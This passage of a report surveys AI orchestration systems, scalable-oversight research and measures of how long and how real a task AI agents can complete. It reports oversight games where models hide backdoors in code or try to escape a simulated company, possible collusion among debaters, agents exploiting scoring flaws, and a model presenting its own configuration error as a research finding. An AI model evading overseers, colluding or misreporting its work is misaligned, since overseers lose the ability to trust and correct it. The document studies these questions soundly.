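Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested these ideas on people between 2018 and 2020 under the name "factored cognition". In one design, programmers each worked on a problem for ten minutes before passing it to the next person. In an experiment that Ought described in January 2020, participants judged short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw only one step of an argument and did not see the review. This exposed some false claims, because the argument for a false claim often contained a step that looked implausible by itself. But participants disagreed so often about single steps that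 the method was unreliable even for arguments of one to five steps.

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to summarise whole books by splitting the task into smaller ones. The model could read only about 1,500 words at a time, so it summarised each passage, then summarised the summaries, and continued until one was left. People could judge most of these steps without reading the book. Readers who knew the book rated the final summary six out of seven, about the average for a human-written one, only 5% of the time, and five out of seven 15% of the time. Many of the summaries read like lists of events.

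The researchers suspected that splitting the text was partly to blame. A summary of a mystery's first chapter may drop a detail that becomes important only in the last. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance. The model, which could not see the rest of the chapter, reported a marriage proposal.

Later models mostly don't need to split a book to summarize it, because a 100,000-word novel takes up about 130,000 tokens, which fits in a leading model's context window. Splitting a task can still make a model's reasoning easier to inspect. Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2023 that when a model answered subquestions in separate contexts, its stated reasoning more closely matched what determined its answers, though the answers were somewhat less accurate.

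The Towers of Hanoi and Fermat projects were split much further, because an agent could do each part without seeing the rest. A model often needs to see other parts of a novel to summarise one passage.

### Many narrow services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes an alternative to a single general agent. Companies develop AI systems as products that perform particular tasks. Drexler expects a large collection of such services to be able to do everything a general agent could, including developing new services. Each service would have a bounded task with limited time and resources, and none would need goals beyond its task. Services with different designs and training would also be less likely to work together against their users.

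In the translation, one service could map the dependencies, another translate files and a third compare the outputs of the old and new programs. None would need to understand the whole project. But something still has to decide how the new program represents errors, and change the plan when a library turns out to have no counterpart in Rust. Cursor's planners built three versions of one component because none had information about the others' designs.

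In Drexler's scheme, planning can be a service too. One service proposes plans, others criticise them, and people choose. This suits a decision that comes up once a year, such as whether to build a bridge. A software project may need a new plan every hour, which makes the people choosing the bottleneck again. If the owner lets the planning service call the others without approval, the collection behaves much like a general agent. Coordination is therefore the ability that limits this approach.

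### Small models that direct larger ones

Another proposal is to let a weaker, trusted model direct stronger ones. In 2025 two groups trained small models to do this, mainly to improve scores and reduce costs. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) started from Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The resulting model, Orchestrator-8B, works for up to 50 turns. On each turn it reasons about the task, calls a tool and reads the result. The tools include web search, a program for running code, specialised mathematics models and much larger general models such as GPT-5.

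During training, a wrong final answer earned no reward, and the reward for a right one depended on the money and time spent and on the user's preferences among the tools. GPT-5 checked whether each answer matched the known solution. NVIDIA's *Train Small Orchestration Agents to Solve Big Problems* reports that the training used only 552 synthetic problems and 1,296 prompts.

The table compares Orchestrator-8B with other lead models on Humanity's Last Exam (hard questions from many subjects), FRAMES (questions whose answers combine facts from several sources) and τ²-Bench (calling software functions). The costs are averages for the first two tests.

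| Lead model | What it could call | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Basic tools | 4.7% | 26.5% | 40.7% | 1.3¢ |
| Qwen3-8B | Basic tools and other models | 30.6% | 68.9% | 72.3% | 27.6¢ |
| Orchestrator-8B | Basic tools and other models | 37.1% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 9.2¢ |
| GPT-5 | Basic tools | 35.1% | 74.0% | 77.7% | 30.2¢ |
| GPT-5 | Basic tools and other models | 21.2% | 57.5% | 62.3% | 17.8¢ |

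The small model scored slightly higher than GPT-5 with basic tools, at less than a third of the cost. At least four-fifths of its gain over Qwen3-8B with basic tools came from access to the other models, since the untrained version improved nearly as much. Training mainly reduced cost, by two-thirds. GPT-5 got worse when it could call other models because it relied too much on the weaker GPT-5-mini.

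The scores also depended on the helpers. Su and colleagues replaced them with models that Orchestrator-8B had not used in training, and GPT-5 was not among the replacements. Orchestrator-8B still did better than every other lead model they tested, but its score on Humanity's Last Exam fell to 22.0%.

The second group, at the Japanese company Sakana AI, trained a seven-billion-parameter model that plans the whole job at once (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025, *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*). For each of up to five steps, it writes an instruction, chooses a model to carry it out, and lists the earlier results that model may see. For a programming problem, it might assign one model to devise an algorithm and another to write the code. During training, it earned a reward of 0 for a plan the system could not read, 0.5 for a readable plan that led to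 a wrong answer, and 1 for a plan that led to a right answer. The training used 960 problems and two H100 processors.

The Conductor averaged 77.3% on seven tests when its workers were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and four open configurations. GPT-5 alone averaged 74.8%. Some of the differences were tiny, such as a gain of 2.5 points on a 30-question mathematics competition, which is less than one question. The Conductor also used three model calls on average, so the two did not use equal computation.

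The gap was wider in a cheaper setting with short answers and little reasoning. The Conductor averaged 72.4% on four tests, while the best single model averaged 67.6%, even with an output limit five times as large. The Conductor cost about 2.4 cents a question, half as much as a method that combines answers from many models but four times as much as a simple router that picks one model.

Nielsen and colleagues also let the Conductor name itself as a worker, so that it could read a result and write a new plan. This setup resembles one branch of HCH. It raised the score on BigCodeBench, a programming test, from 37.8% to 40.0%.

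### The 2026 successors

These methods became commercial products in 2026. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two models. Fugu picks one worker each time it receives input, and Fugu-Ultra writes plans of up to five steps, as the Conductor does. The three named workers were Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Fugu-Ultra beat the best of them on seven of 11 tests, tied on one and lost on three. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair, it scored 73.7%, compared with 69.2% for Opus.

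Fugu scored 59.0% on the same test. Sending every problem to Opus would have worked better if the scores are comparable, but they may not be, because Sakana AI took most of the workers' scores from their developers, who may have used different harnesses. On Karpathy's autoresearch task, Fugu-Ultra's average lead over the best single model was smaller than the variation between runs.

In September, Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026) announced a cheaper model and a stronger one. Fugu Ultra v2 scored 48.3 on Chartography, a test of reading charts, while Claude Fable 5, which was not among its workers, scored 29.5. A director can therefore beat a strong model that it doesn't use. Other developers are working on similar systems. *Uno-Orchestra* (2026) describes a router that either answers a question itself or divides it into a dependency graph for other models, and in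 August NVIDIA released a library for routing work between models.

### Choosing a helper and judging its work

NVIDIA describes its orchestrator as a "supervisor" of the larger models, but a model can choose helpers well without being able to check their work. Suppose one helper answers 90% of mathematics questions and 60% of chemistry questions correctly, and another does the reverse. On an even mix, either helper alone scores 75%, while a router that can distinguish mathematics from chemistry scores 90% without reading any answers. It still can't identify which 10% of the answers are wrong, and a project that needs all 20 of its answers to be right would succeed only about 12% of the time.

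Fugu's first stage of training taught it this kind of choice. Sakana AI ran every worker several times on questions with known answers and calculated each worker's average score, r. It then trained Fugu to select worker j with probability

exp(rⱼ/τ) / (sum of exp(r/τ) over all workers)

where τ controls how strongly Fugu favours the best worker. The formula rewards accurate knowledge of the workers' past results. It doesn't reward finding a mistake in a new answer. A later stage trained Fugu on longer tasks, where it could see earlier results, but the reward still depended on whether the task succeeded.

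The Conductor normally writes its entire plan before any worker has answered, and the last worker's output goes to the user without the Conductor reading it. Its plans often include a verification step, but one of the large models carries it out. That works as long as the large model is honest and competent, but it isn't evidence that the Conductor, a small model, could catch a stronger model's mistake.

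Orchestrator-8B reads what its helpers return, so it must judge their work to some extent. But Su and colleagues removed synthetic tasks that existing models failed in all eight attempts, so training gave it little practice in judging work that the available models could not already do. The training also needed an answer key, which judgment tasks don't have. The helpers in all these experiments were trying to give right answers, and a supervisor of more capable agents may also have to notice when those agents are not trying to.

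### Oversight across a capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied that harder case with games between an overseer and an adversary. They gave each model an Elo rating, the measure that chess players use, for its skill in each role. If the overseer has rating G and the adversary has rating H, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

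They then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. By the same formula, people would prefer a model rated 400 points higher about 91% of the time. The table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the adversary's general rating is 400 points higher than the overseer's.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success | What changed with more capable models |
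|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent through discussion | 13.5% | Both sides improved, overseers faster |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% (guessing gives 50%) | Judges improved, debaters did not |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% | Attackers improved faster than overseers |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% | Overseers improved, the escaping AI hardly did |

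The estimates generally fall further as the gap grows, except that Debate levels off near 50%. They already allow for oversight in stages, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Suppose that overseers have a 300-point advantage in a game over equally capable adversaries, that skill on both sides rises point for point with general ability, and that the final adversary is 600 points more capable than the first overseer. With a single stage, the overseer is 300 points behind and wins 15% of the time. With three stages of 200 points each, the overseer is 100 points ahead in each and wins 64% of the time, so all three stages succeed 26% of the time. Using four stages lowers this to 24%, because there is one more chance to fail. Extra stages don't help if overseers have no advantage at equal ability.

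The percentages are less certain than the general pattern. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest attackers won barely half their games against the weakest overseers, so the 10% seems to depend on extending the fitted lines to untested models. Stronger attackers were also more likely to produce a working backdoor, but no better at hiding one. In Wargames, a more capable adversary had little extra success, so the low figure probably reflects a game that favours escape more than the capability gap.

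Engels and colleagues also acknowledge that they told models to act deceptively instead of training them to, and that they tested oversight only one stage at a time. The models dated from early 2025 or earlier. An honest but fallible subagent should be easier to supervise than these adversaries.

A lead agent may oversee stronger agents more effectively by asking two of them to argue for opposite conclusions than by inspecting one agent's code, because better judges gained an advantage that better debaters did not cancel out. At a gap of 400 points, however, the judge was estimated to do barely better than a coin toss. The method also assumes that the debaters really oppose each other, but advanced agents might cooperate to mislead the judge.

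### Whether project skill can stay limited

A more basic objection is that an assistant with the skills to run a project cannot remain limited. Those skills include planning, remembering what is unfinished, explaining a task, noticing trouble and changing course, and an agent needs the same skills to act for a long time. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that training AI systems to be more effective also makes them more driven and more like agents.

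The experiments give this some support. Nielsen and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Conductor that learned to pick the same workers as the larger one but scored lower because it wrote worse instructions. Briefing workers required more general ability than choosing them, which required little. Overseers also improved as their general ability increased in all four oversight games, though only slightly in Backdoor Code. Orchestrator-8B is small, but it already counts as an agent rather than a conversational assistant because it takes up to 50 turns, spends money and acts on the results without asking anyone.

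Other results suggest that the skills are partly separable. After training, an eight-billion-parameter model used helpers better than GPT-5 did, although it was much less capable by itself. In *TASTE*, strong agents did little better than guessing when they chose between research proposals, so skill at long tasks does not guarantee good judgment. A developer might be able to train a model's judgment without training it to work for days, though no published experiment has shown this for a whole project.

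A developer can also limit what an assistant may do, whatever its skills. The assistant could know how to run a project but have no tools, no memory between conversations and no authority to start an agent without approval. This would make it safer, but the owner would be relying on the harness and the assistant's willingness to accept the limits, not on its inability to act. Requiring approval also makes a person the bottleneck again. Reading 200 briefs slows the project down, and approving only a general plan gives the person very little control over what follows.

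The objection is therefore strongest for projects that depend on judgment, where an assistant has to understand the work nearly as well as the agents that do it. It is weaker where a machine can check the result. With Lean, an assistant could safely accept a proof it could not have written or followed, provided the formal statement was right. In the translation, good tests would let a limited assistant reject many faulty files from stronger agents. It would still need help deciding what the tests should require and whether the owner could maintain the finished program.

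## Measuring how long a task an AI system can complete

Before an owner builds a team of agents, it helps to know how much work one agent can finish alone. The best-known measure of this is METR's time horizon, which uses a skilled person's working time as its unit. A model that answers quick questions and one that works for days can therefore be compared on the same scale.

### From timed tasks to a curve

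METR starts with tasks that a program can score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used the 170 tasks that Ord later analysed. One of the shortest, which takes three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A one-minute task is to look up a fact on Wikipedia. A task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to speed up a share-trading simulation by a factor of 30.

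Next, people complete timed attempts at the tasks. The 2025 study used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the people as professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, who generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is four hours, so a single slow attempt has less effect than it would on an ordinary average.

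The model then attempts each task about six to eight times. People review suspicious runs in case the agent passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the chance of success p on a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives

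80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Suppose a model makes the same number of attempts at tasks of four lengths.

| Human time | Observed success | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 95% | 94% |
| 2 hours | 78% | 80% |
| 8 hours | 52% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 19% | 20% |

In the best fit, h is about eight hours and β is about 1, so the 50% horizon is eight hours and the 80% horizon is two hours. A model with the same 50% horizon but a flatter curve (β = 0.6) would have an 80% horizon of only 48 minutes.

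### From one hour to 27

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that the best models had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. This horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long and followed a similar trend. The researchers calculated that if the trend continued, the 50% horizon would reach a working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

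Growth was already faster than that, though how much faster depends on the starting date. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The new set of tasks also changed earlier models' scores. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, to just over three and a half hours, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by more than half.

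Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours on this suite, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. By March, she considered that forecast much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

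In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. According to Newsroom America, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The 27-hour figure does not cover the judgment tasks in the same update.

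The 3.6-month doubling time lies between the two estimates from January, 4.3 and 2.9 months, so it is not evidence that growth sped up further during 2026. It also roughly agrees with the horizon's growth from 50 minutes to 27 hours in 20 months, which is five doublings, or one every four months. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach a working month around September 2027, more than a year before the earliest date in the 2025 projection.

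METR also compared models directly with skilled people on its coding and optimisation tasks, and the models usually matched or beat them. The same models fail half of all 27-hour tasks, but in the data Ord analysed, people failed most tasks of even twelve hours. A 50% success rate at a given length can therefore be better than a typical professional would manage in the same conditions.

### How long the tasks really take

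The horizon can be only as accurate as the human times used to calculate it. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them, and the other 26 times were estimates. Across the whole suite, 29% of the times were estimates, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

Measured times also vary widely. In a research note of March 2026, METR calculated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. These errors don't cancel out among the longest tasks, because a task is more likely to rank among them if somebody overestimated its length. A rough correction lowered the horizons of the best models by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Treating every task longer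 than eight hours as an eight-hour task lowered them by 10% to 15%.

Failed human attempts introduce an error in the opposite direction. METR averages only the times of successful attempts, but the people who would have needed longest are probably the most likely to give up or run out of time, so the recorded task lengths would be too short. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

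ErnestScribbler also calculated that if all the human times were wrong by the typical difference between one person and another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3, up or down. METR's figures imply a similar factor, about 2.2. If the new tasks are similar, a horizon reported as 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

The doubling time is much more reliable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. An error that multiplies all task lengths by the same amount does not affect it. For example, if a horizon appears to grow from one hour to eight but actually grew from 2.3 hours to 18.4, it doubled three times in both cases. The trend would be wrong only if the error changed with the length of the task. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. An ordinary professional would then take longer on those tasks than the recorded times,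 and horizons would be growing faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

The time a task takes also depends on how well the person doing it knows the work. When Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors and the regular maintainers fix problems in METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. METR advises readers to think of a task's length as the time a new employee or a freelancer would need. By that ratio, someone who had maintained the 200-file program for years might finish a "27-hour" change to it in 1.5 to 5.5 hours, and so would save much less than 27 hours by delegating it.

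### What happens when models outgrow the test

METR can locate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time only if the model fails enough of the tasks. Opus 4.6 passed so many that the 95% confidence interval for its estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours on the January suite are unreliable.

The suite has so few hard tasks that a handful can decide the result, and METR gives its measurement of Opus 4.6 as an example. About 15% of the suite is public, so a model might have seen those tasks in training. When METR left them out, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from just under 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few tasks from RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects that the model did well on the RE-Bench tasks simply because they involve optimisation, which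 it is good at.

The logistic curve can also distort the estimates. It predicts that a capable model will almost never fail a very short task, so when a model occasionally does, the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to allow for those failures. To show the effect, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change only improved its record. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

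METR had also made the mistake of penalizing steep slopes in its fitting procedure, which flattened the curves further. When it removed the penalty in March, its estimates of recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%. METR has responded to criticism of its statistics by saying that most reasonable alternatives give results inside its published confidence intervals, which are very wide, and that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve.

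Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, question the assumption in METR's curve that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI system by the same amount. They reanalysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks without that assumption and predicted success on unseen tasks better than METR's type of curve did. They found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than those taking two. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

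The correction mainly affects models from the time of GPT-4. For the strongest models in the data, the old and new curves are nearly the same. But Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty could level off again among longer tasks, or rise unusually steeply. If difficulty hardly rises between 30-hour and 100-hour tasks, a small improvement in a model could triple its horizon, and the chart would not show anything unusual.

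### Why longer tasks are so expensive

Adding long tasks would narrow the confidence intervals, but people have to do the tasks first. Suppose METR wanted 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, with two successful human attempts at each. The successful attempts alone would take 3,200 hours, more than all the timed work in the 2025 study. Many attempts would also fail. In the largest group of tasks in that study, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. At the same success rate, and if failed attempts lasted as long as successful ones, the total would be over 6,200 hours, or more than $900,000 at $150 an hour. The success rate would probably be lower on tasks this long.

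Somebody also has to write the tasks and check that they work. When METR prepared its January suite, it revised 53 of the original 170 tasks and removed 15, usually because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could easily cheat. If such a fault is discovered late, people may have to be timed on the task again, which is a lot of work when the task takes most of a week.

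A round of model testing on the January suite involves about 1,000 runs. It should take a day but usually takes one to two weeks, because the infrastructure breaks, tasks need repairs and people have to review suspicious runs.

A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year. If 27 hours is right for November 2026 and growth continues at this rate, METR would need tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, to find the length at which the best models succeed half the time a year later. Estimating how long people would take avoids most of the expense of timing them, which is presumably why so many long tasks have estimated times. But estimates are less accurate than measurements, and faults in a task may go unnoticed if no person has attempted it.

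### What a time horizon does not mean

A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 27 hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The horizon does not show that a model can run for 27 hours, or limit it to that. OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, and an agent with a short horizon could work for a month on a long list of easy jobs.

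The 50% is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes in METR's first estimate. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A lead agent therefore gains less from asking for the same work again than it would if every task had a 50% chance of success. Suppose the model succeeds half the time on each task in the mixed group, and a perfect check identifies any success. Three attempts at every task would raise the overall success rate from 50% to about 63%. If every task had a 50% chance of success, three attempts would raise it to 88%. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across models, with every attempt having the same result in 83% of model-task pairs.

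The horizon at high reliability is even harder to estimate from the curve. In the worked example, the model with an eight-hour horizon would have a 99% horizon of about five minutes if the slope were 1, but 14 seconds if it were 0.6. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. It expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the others, but an owner can't tell from a growth rate how large a part an agent can complete almost every time.

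The tasks are also tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that projections from METR's chart far exceed what models manage in OpenAI's and Google's own work.

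### Testing the ability to lead

METR deliberately leaves out tasks that people could easily divide. It would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system where each fix exposes another problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. This is a good test of whether a model can keep a long task on course. But a lead agent adds most when the work can be divided, as in the 200-file translation, and it then has to write briefs, decide the order of the parts and reject bad results. Even if the harness lets a model start subagents, a pass or a fail doesn't show whether the model used them well.

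A test of how well a model leads other agents would have to give each lead model the same projects, subagents, tools and budget, so that any consistent difference in the results came from the lead. The projects would have to be too large for the lead to finish alone, because otherwise it may hardly delegate, as happened in *DecisionBench*.

The subagents would also have to vary, with some weaker than the lead and some stronger, because a model that briefs weak subagents well may be unable to judge the work of strong ones. The testers could also plant faults in a known share of the work the subagents return, then count how many of those faults the lead accepts and how much good work it rejects. This would measure how well the lead checks work separately from how well it plans.

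A project's structure matters as much as its size. A hundred hours of work might consist of 200 independent files or a chain of files that each depend on the one before. A good lead agent would use many subagents for the first project and few for the second, while a lead that always delegates would do well only on the first. Some projects should come with tests and others without, and in some the owner should change the goal halfway through. A single agent would also need to attempt each project with the same amount of computation, to show whether having a team helped.

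Four lead models, three sets of subagents, two project shapes, and versions with and without tests make 48 combinations. Ten projects for each would require 480 runs. At $1,339 a run, the price of Cursor's cheaper attempt at rebuilding SQLite, these runs would cost about $640,000, not counting the single-agent runs.

The human comparison might be cheaper than the one for a time horizon. METR times a person doing all the work, but in this test a skilled project manager could take the lead agent's place and direct the same subagents. The testers would pay for the manager's hours and the subagents' tokens, but not for a person to translate 200 files.

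## How AI systems do on real work

Even a well-designed test of leadership would use projects with clear goals and an agreed way to score the results. At work, people hand over tasks that are vague, depend on knowledge nobody wrote down, or change halfway through. In 2026 several organisations published figures on how AI systems do with such tasks, and they are well below what the benchmarks suggest.

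### Delegated research at OpenAI

OpenAI estimates that its agents finished a larger share of delegated research tasks without human intervention in October 2026 than in March. The share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours (*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, 18 November 2026).

The human times for these tasks are estimates, whereas METR times people on many of its own tasks. OpenAI's earlier report from September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), describes the basic method. An AI agent classified researchers' sessions with coding agents. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would need and counted only those whose outcome it could establish. It also left out chart points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI updated the method for November,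 according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

Leaving out sessions with uncertain outcomes probably over-represents work that is easy to check. After a session spent repairing a broken program, it is usually clear whether the program runs, but a session spent choosing an experiment may leave no evidence of whether the choice was good. The 46% figure therefore mostly reflects checkable tasks, though less tidy ones than those in a benchmark.

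The success rate depends heavily on whether anyone intervenes. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. If that was also true in March, agents succeeded on more than 26% of these tasks when successes with help are included, compared with 13% without help.

This also explains how OpenAI could announce in September that it had an automated "research intern" while its agents still failed most day-long tasks when left alone. The company defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, so a system can meet the definition and still need supervision.

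Success varied widely with the kind of work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users). GPT-6 Astra had done much better on similar work in RSIBench-Infra, which gave it a fixed target and a way to measure progress. The agents may have failed because code for a working service also has to fit a large existing system and satisfy the people who maintain it.

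### How the choice of tasks moves the figure

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% can't be attributed to better models alone. Such a change could have a large effect. Suppose researchers delegated only monitoring, which succeeded 79% of the time, and serving code, which succeeded 25% of the time. If monitoring grew from 20% of the tasks to 60%, overall success would rise from 36% to 57% with no improvement in the agents.

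There is some evidence of such a shift. OpenAI found that the use of agents for monitoring runs and for technical help increased notably between January and August. Researchers had also had months to learn which requests tend to fail, so they could avoid those requests or word them better. But they were also delegating more high-level and longer work, which would lower success rates if those tasks were harder than others of the same length. Grouping tasks by length removes only part of this problem, since two three-hour tasks can be very different. To separate the causes, OpenAI could give old and new models the same sample of past requests.

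The agents were already useful at these success rates. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, writing the brief takes 10 minutes, and checking the result takes 20. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task from the beginning. By the break-even rule for delegation, handing the task over saves the researcher time on average if the agent's chance of success is above 17%, assuming the check catches every failure.

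Researchers' behaviour fits this calculation. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at OpenAI's public prices, 62% more than in September, and the agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Neither figure measures the quality of the work. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The choice was hypothetical, and other researchers complained in interviews about "AI slop" and the agents' poor judgment.

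People still supplied the direction. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote between January and August. Interviewees credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

### Code changes at Google

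Google DeepMind's figures also suggest that AI systems need supervision. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for the model released in October, concludes that some parts of AI research are becoming automated, with people still involved, but that the whole process has not sped up significantly.

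The 88% would include anyone who steered or contributed, whether they corrected one word of a request or rewrote half the code, so it is not a failure rate. Some people may also have stepped in out of habit when the agent would have managed alone. The remaining 12% cannot be compared with OpenAI's 46%, because a change to a program may take five minutes or five days, while OpenAI's figure covers tasks of a given length with known outcomes.

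The figure helps explain how AI can write most of the code without speeding up the whole process much. If a person has to read, redirect or approve nearly every change, the work can go only as fast as that person does. OpenAI expects the same in its own research, with the tasks hardest to automate taking up a growing share of people's effort.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the estimate weights each task by how long it would take a person. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings, which is a weakness because models tend to rate their own work too highly.

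### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Company figures cover whatever tasks employees chose to delegate. Epoch AI instead gave several models the same tasks from its own work, including research planning, data analysis and graphic design, and judged the results as it would judge an employee's. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described the first round. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, and their work met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely automate the task.

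Epoch AI published a second round with newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in the hand grading and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

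A model that scores 82% may save less than 82% of the work, because the requirements it misses may be the hardest ones and somebody has to find the mistakes before fixing them. In October the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

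A lead agent that received this report would need to ask why so many answers were missing. The report would have passed a check for completeness and correct arithmetic.

The models also had trouble learning from examples. Epoch AI gave Fable 5.1 many samples of its graphic style and asked for a new chart. The model crowded too much information into the chart, while an Epoch AI designer produced a simple one. In November the models still reused existing ideas in research tasks, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. Better briefs might help with some of this, but someone who already knew the main findings would have little need for an agent to look for them.

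No model passed any task, but Epoch AI had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. The number of tasks removed would then be a better measure of progress than the scores on the remaining tasks. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, had earlier tried to automate his own job, and that attempt failed on every task.

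### Freelance projects and a shop

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It tests AI systems on 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for, from 23 fields such as design, architecture and video production. People compare the AI system's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's work. In the first results, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects (about six), and GPT-5 on 1.7%.

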